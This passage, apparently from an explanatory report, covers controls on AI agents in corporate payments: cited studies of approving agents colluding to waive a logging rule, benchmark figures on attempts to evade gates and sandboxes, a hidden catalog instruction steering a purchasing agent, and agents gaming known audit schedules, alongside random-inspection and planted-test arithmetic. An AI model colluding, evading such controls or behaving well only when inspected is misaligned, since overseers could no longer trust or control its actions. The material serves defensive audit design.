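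An auditor who finds two clerks waiving a rule might reassign one of them. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested the equivalent on three other models in the same kind of game by wiping one agent's memory after both had begun accepting without the log. With the rewards turned off, the wiped agent always followed the rule, but the agent that kept its memory still broke it in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model.

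When the rewards continued, the fresh agent usually learned to break the rule too. Even when the two agents were different models, they went back to accepting each other's work within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. A penalty with an audit message naming the violation worked well on only one of the three models. The other two still accepted each other's work in more than 80 percent of rounds.

Letting the complete logs through worked much better. Agents that had been breaking the rule then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. If the factory's approving agent is supposed to see goods receipts that rarely arrive on time, the company should fix their delivery before replacing the agent.

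### Four roles tested on 313 cases

Jing tested a stricter separation of duties. A planner drafts an action, and a gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate is ordinary software with a policy of 17 rules. Jing's system lost log records under heavy use.

The benchmark of 313 cases covers computer commands, not payments, and includes both legitimate tasks and attacks. The main results come from 117 attempts to evade the controls:

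| Controls in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | 98.3% |
| Simple gate | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% |

The sandbox is an operating-system barrier that limits what a program can change, regardless of the gate's decision. It accounts for the entire drop from 30.8 to 7.7 percent, so much of the protection came from a hard limit on access. An accounting system can set a similar limit by preventing the agent that makes payments from editing the supplier file.

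These figures are based on the assumption that the agent approves its own request whenever the gate requires a person's approval. They apply to a company where nobody supervises the gate, and an attentive person might stop more of the attacks.

Instructions to the model were a poor substitute for the gate. Jing told three language models to require approval before any dangerous action and tested them on a sample of the benchmark cases. Measured the same way, they let through 90 to 100 percent of the attempts to evade the controls.

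Jing also made each approval valid only once and only for the exact action the gate had approved. Checking this again just before execution let the system block 90 percent of attempts to misuse an approval, up from 61 percent. A company can apply the same principle to payments, so that an approval to pay $48,200 to one account does not cover a different account or a second payment.

The system refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1 percent. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from 5 to 22 percent. All six refusals happened because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of permitted locations, so better configuration might avoid some of them. If the same rate applied to 100,000 payments a month, the company would have to sort out about 11,000 refusals.

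Jing's results support dividing duties between an agent and fixed software. They do not show that a second agent would do as well in place of the software gate, and Jing did not test collusion between agents.

### What a fixed rule or a person adds

A fixed rule does not share a language model's blind spots, and it always returns the same result for the same input. The three models in Jing's test gave the same answer on all five attempts in only 49 to 71 percent of cases. They cost an average of $0.22 per decision, though the most expensive cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest. At the average price, reviewing 100,000 payments a month would cost $22,000, while the gate made no model calls.

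But someone has to write and maintain the rule, and that person's right to change it belongs in the conflict table.

A company can have a rule approve routine cases and a person approve exceptions. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) describes a trading system that works this way. A fixed check clears each trade that complies with the client's investment limits. If a trade breaks a limit and the user requests an override, the system holds the trade until someone with the right to grant overrides, other than the submitter, approves it. The prototype recorded trades but did not execute them, so it provides no evidence that the design prevents losses.

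At the factory, the same design would automatically release a matched payment to a confirmed account. A payment to an unconfirmed account would wait for an employee who did not request it and cannot change the agents' instructions.

That employee can obtain evidence the agents lack, for example by calling the supplier at a number already on file. People's mistakes may also overlap less. Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. That estimate is probably too high, because Kohli drew the answers at random from a large pool, which hides any habits that particular people share.

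Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* reports that in ACFE's study, the median loss was 55 percent lower at companies with management review than at those without it. Other differences between the companies may explain part of the gap.

The main drawback of human approval is the time it takes. Spending two minutes on each of 100,000 payments a month would take about 3,300 hours, the work of roughly 21 full-time employees. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that human oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. An approver with a long queue may end up reading only the agent's summary, so the second login adds no independent evidence.

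In the earlier example, the rule for unconfirmed accounts flagged 70 payments in a month. At 15 minutes each, including a call to the supplier, one person could check them all in about 18 hours. The other 99,930 payments would go out without anyone reviewing them.

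## What the checks cannot see, and what random inspection adds

Some of those 99,930 unreviewed payments may be harmful even though they go to the right accounts, and some harm does not appear in the payment records. A company can find some of this harm by examining transactions at random.

### Four kinds of harm that leave little trace

An agent may act within its authority but for the wrong purpose. Suppose the factory lets its purchasing agent choose among three approved packaging suppliers, and a hidden instruction in one supplier's catalog leads the agent to keep choosing that one. Each order is within the agent's authority and at an approved price, so no control would flag it. Quotes from the other two suppliers might reveal the pattern after several months, if someone other than the agent collected them. ACFE classes comparable conduct by people as corruption, a category that includes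 conflicts of interest and kickbacks. Corruption occurred in 45 percent of the frauds in its 2026 study and 61 percent of those in manufacturing.

An anomaly test that relearns what is normal from recent data can also miss a slow change. For example, an agent that pays the factory's freight bills might accept a slightly higher fuel surcharge each month, and each increase would become part of the baseline for judging the next. Comparing the payments with the carrier's contract would reveal the overcharge, because the contract's terms stay the same.

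An allowance for sampling error can hide a steady bias in much the same way. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated an organization that overstates a rate by five percentage points when reporting it to an auditor. The auditor flags a report only if the reported rate r differs from the true rate by more than 1.96√(r(1 − r)/n), where n is the number of records behind the report. At a reported rate of 50 percent, this allows a gap of 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 records and 9.8 with 100. The auditor caught the overstatement at the first audit when the reports covered 1,000 records, but never when they covered 100. Requiring at least 500 records solved this, but would also flag honest reports about small groups.

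Work left undone is harder to find, because there may be no transaction to test. Suppose ten pumps in a later delivery are cracked and the warehouse sends them back. The supplier owes the factory a credit of $12,050, but the agent never claims it. The ledger contains no false entry. The warehouse's record of returns would show that a credit was due, and the supplier's statement might too.

A list of completed work can also look complete when it isn't. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that checked 3,413 public addresses with verification software. It had to exclude 82 of them because the software might have read only part of the content, and 74 of those readings had stopped exactly at the software's size limit. A digital signature on such a record would prove that nobody had altered it, but not that it covered everything.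 Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the reading finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. At the factory, the agent's monthly list of exceptions should include the number of invoices it covers, so that an auditor can compare this with the number received.

Other harm happens outside the ledger. For example, a hospital's billing agent might open the file of a patient whose bill it isn't handling and send the contents to an outsider. Neither act would appear in the billing records. But the access log would record that the agent opened the file, and comparing the log with the agent's assigned bills would show that it had no reason to.

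### Tests that the other party knows

Hospital employees who misuse patient records are also the main example in *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013). The paper belongs to a branch of game theory that studies how an inspector should use a limited number of inspections against someone who may break the rules and adapts to the inspector's plan. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field.

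An agent that knows a check's fixed limit or schedule can work out which of its actions the company will examine. It may learn the limit or schedule by reading the company's control policy or seeing which entries come back for review. This knowledge is much less useful when the check compares the agent's work with a record the agent can't influence, such as the protected list of supplier accounts.

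In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, random inspection caught misreporting only when the schedule stayed secret. The auditor examined four of 12 reporting periods, chosen at random. When the organization knew which four, it reported honestly in those and overstated its figures in the other eight, and the auditor never caught it in 30 runs. When the organization didn't know, the auditor caught it in all 30, on average by about the second period. The auditor also caught it every time when the organization tried to guess the schedule and report honestly in the periods it guessed.

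The simulation favors the auditor because every inspection reveals the true figure. Burnat and Davidson also scripted the organization's behavior, so their results do not show how often a real organization or agent would try this.

The auditor can publish the general policy and keep the timing secret. Blocki and colleagues design their audits to work even if the other party knows the probability of each inspection, just as a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends some random audits for AI agents, because agents might otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

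Surprise inspections also have a weakness if their number is fixed, because they stop deterring violations once the other party knows they are used up. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector whose visits the other party can count. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in 12 months, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from it. The best plan is to inspect in the first month with a probability of 1/13, in the second with a probability of 1/12 if the inspection is still unused, and so on. If the inspector commits to this plan, the other party obeys the rules as long as the inspection remains, but has no reason to afterward. A company can avoid this problem by giving every transaction a fresh chance of inspection, with no annual quota.

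These models assume that the other party weighs its gain against a penalty, which an agent may not do. Even for people, a small chance of inspection deters theft only if the penalty is severe. If the company examines 2 percent of transactions and a thief keeps nothing from those it examines, the penalty would have to be at least 49 times the gain to make theft unprofitable on average. An outsider who hides an instruction in an invoice may risk very little, and it is unclear what would count as a penalty for the agent. Random inspection should find bad transactions even if it deters nobody.

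Testing more often does not necessarily deter people either. Gonzalez (2012), in *When is Computerized Continuous Auditing Less Effective at Deterring Fraud?*, compared continuous and periodic audits in experiments. Continuous auditing reduced participants' sense that they had an opportunity to commit fraud less than periodic auditing did when the chance of detection was low, and more when it was high. Neither difference appeared in how often participants actually committed fraud, possibly because the experiments' neutral language made cheating easier to justify.

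### How far staying within the limits reduces the damage

Even a test that everyone knows can be worth having, because an agent that has to stay within the test's limits can't steal as much or as quickly. A rule that blocks payments above $100,000 limits each theft to that amount. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the organization that guessed when to report honestly misreported 36 percent less in the periods the auditor did not examine than one that overstated its figures every time.

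ACFE's figures on fraud by people partly support this argument. Expense-reimbursement frauds went undetected for a median of 18 months but cost only about $1,900 a month, compared with $8,800 for check and payment tampering. The main counterexample is corruption. A corrupt purchase can have a proper order, receipt and approval, yet corruption cost $12,500 a month, more than any other type except financial statement fraud. Limits on size seem to restrain petty theft better than they restrain large decisions made for the wrong reason.

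A limit on each transaction also does little to restrain an agent that handles many transactions. At 100,000 payments a month, a tolerance of $5 per payment would allow monthly losses of up to $500,000, so the company also needs a limit on the total of these small differences. Such limits do not help with leaked data, since a single message can contain the whole supplier file.

### The arithmetic of random inspection

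Random inspection can catch a bad transaction that looks normal. Suppose each transaction has an independent chance p of selection, and reviewers recognize every bad one they examine. Each bad transaction then escapes inspection with probability 1 − p, and n of them all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If reviewers recognize only a share d of the bad transactions they examine, the probability that all n go undetected rises to (1 − pd)ⁿ. The table shows the results when the company examines 2 percent of transactions.

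| Bad transactions | Chance that all escape if reviewers recognize every one | Chance that all escape if reviewers recognize half |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 67% | 82% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 13% |
| 400 | 0.03% | 1.8% |

Recognizing only half of the bad transactions inspected has the same effect as inspecting half as many transactions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar formula to an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognizes 80 percent of the deficiencies in them. The auditor has a 32 percent chance of finding a given deficiency in one audit and a 69 percent chance over three audits. The book recommends improving recognition with automated checks, or aiming inspections at the riskiest controls, before hiring more auditors.

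For the company that makes 100,000 payments a month, examining 2 percent means 2,000 inspections. At 15 minutes each, they would take 500 hours, the work of about three full-time employees. Even if the reviewers recognized every diversion they examined, they would have only a 33 percent chance of finding any of the month's 20. If the diversions continued at the same rate, the chance of finding at least one would reach 70 percent after three months and 91 percent after six. To have a 95 percent chance within the first month, the company would need to examine about 14 percent of its payments.

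Random inspection therefore exposes frequent misconduct well but often misses rare misconduct. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about audits of AI agents. A single large diversion has only a 2 percent chance of being selected, so the company should examine its largest payments separately.

An inspection that finds no bad payments is also weaker evidence than it seems. If all 2,000 payments in the sample are good, the company can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 150 of the 100,000 are bad. If reviewers find no bad payments but would recognize only half of those they inspect, that limit rises to about 300.

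Half may be realistic for some kinds of review, because people often miss things they rarely see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers in laboratories can miss 40 percent or more of targets when at most one image in ten contains one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which misses quadrupled when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent. A reviewer who examined 2,000 random payments a month would see one of the 20 diversions only about once every two and a half months. Checking a payment is different from searching an image, though, because the reviewer can call the supplier to confirm an account number. That call wouldn't establish whether the factory needed the pumps.

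The formula also assumes that reviewers miss bad transactions independently. Suppose an agent makes 200 bad payments of a single kind, and there is an even chance that reviewers can't recognize that kind at all. The probability that all 200 go undetected is then 51 percent, compared with 13 percent in the table, and examining more payments cannot lower it below 50 percent. Ghanem and Al-Bander find the same kind of lower limit in a model of AI auditors that share a blind spot.

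A sample of payments can't include a credit that the agent never claimed or a file that it leaked. To look for those, the company must also randomly sample warehouse returns and the access log. It can check a sample of freight payments against the carrier's contract to find an overcharge that builds up slowly. Decisions made for the wrong purpose remain the hardest to judge, because a reviewer may find good reasons for any one of them.

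### Surprise audits and lower losses

The best evidence from real companies is about surprise audits. These differ from random samples of transactions because they may cover a whole department or process.

In ACFE's 2026 study of fraud by people, 44 percent of the victims had surprise audits in place when the fraud occurred. Their median loss was $74,000, compared with $149,000 for victims without surprise audits. The median fraud lasted 8 months instead of 16, the largest relative difference for any of the 18 controls ACFE studied.

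Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives about $9,300 a month in both groups. This suggests that frauds at companies with surprise audits ended sooner but took money at about the same rate. The comparison is rough, because a ratio of two medians does not describe any particular fraud.

As with data monitoring, the comparison cannot show that the audits caused the difference. Surprise audits were much more common at victims with at least 100 employees (52 percent) than at smaller ones (16 percent), and every other control in the study was also more common at the larger organizations. ACFE does not report how many of the frauds a surprise audit uncovered.

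### Planted test transactions

A company usually can't calculate its own recall, because it doesn't know how many bad transactions it has missed. It can estimate recall by planting fictitious bad transactions and counting how many its checks catch. Auditors call a setup for running fictitious records through a live system an integrated test facility, and a NIST guide to monitoring tools has an appendix on it.

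At the factory, an auditor might create 20 payments to accounts that no supplier has confirmed and send them through the usual process. Neither the agent nor the reviewers would know which payments were tests. Someone outside the payment team would keep the list and, before any money left the bank, stop the test payments that the checks missed. If the checks flagged 18 of the 20, their measured recall would be 90 percent.

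With so few tests, the true figure could be from about 68 to 99 percent. Planting 100 and catching 90 would narrow the range to between 82 and 95 percent. The company should also report how many legitimate payments the checks flagged, as Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend.

Auditors can also use planted transactions to estimate how often reviewers recognize a bad payment, which is the missing number in the random-inspection formula. If an auditor adds 40 bad payments to the reviewers' samples over a year and the reviewers recognize 20, their true recognition rate is probably between 34 and 66 percent. If the company examines 2 percent of its payments, the chance that 200 bad ones all escape detection is then between 7 and 26 percent.

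GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports some of the clearest published results from covert testing. GAO submitted four fictitious applicants for 2024 to the federal marketplace for subsidized health insurance, which approved all four and paid about $2,350 a month in subsidies for them. The marketplace asked for documents to support some of the applications, but approved them even though GAO never sent any.

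GAO then submitted applications from 20 fictitious people for 2025. The marketplace initially approved 19, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, and 18 still had coverage in September, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month. GAO cautions that the results are illustrative and do not apply to enrollees in general. The test did not involve AI agents, but it shows how a few planted cases can reveal a weakness that ordinary records do not.

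Airports routinely run planted tests, using software that projects recorded images of weapons and bombs onto X-rays of real bags, partly to identify screeners who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, caution that some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Similarly, if a company's test payments are easier to spot than real diversions, the measured recall will be too high.

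Planting test cases is better established as a way to measure reviewers than as a way to improve them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not help readers find more targets than having two people screen each case. Of seven changes tried in earlier experiments on rare targets, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

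A company can also plant tests outside the payment records. It could return some goods, leave the credit for the agent to claim, and see whether anyone notices if the agent doesn't claim it. Decisions made for the wrong purpose are harder to test for, because the auditor needs a case in which the right choice is clear beforehand.
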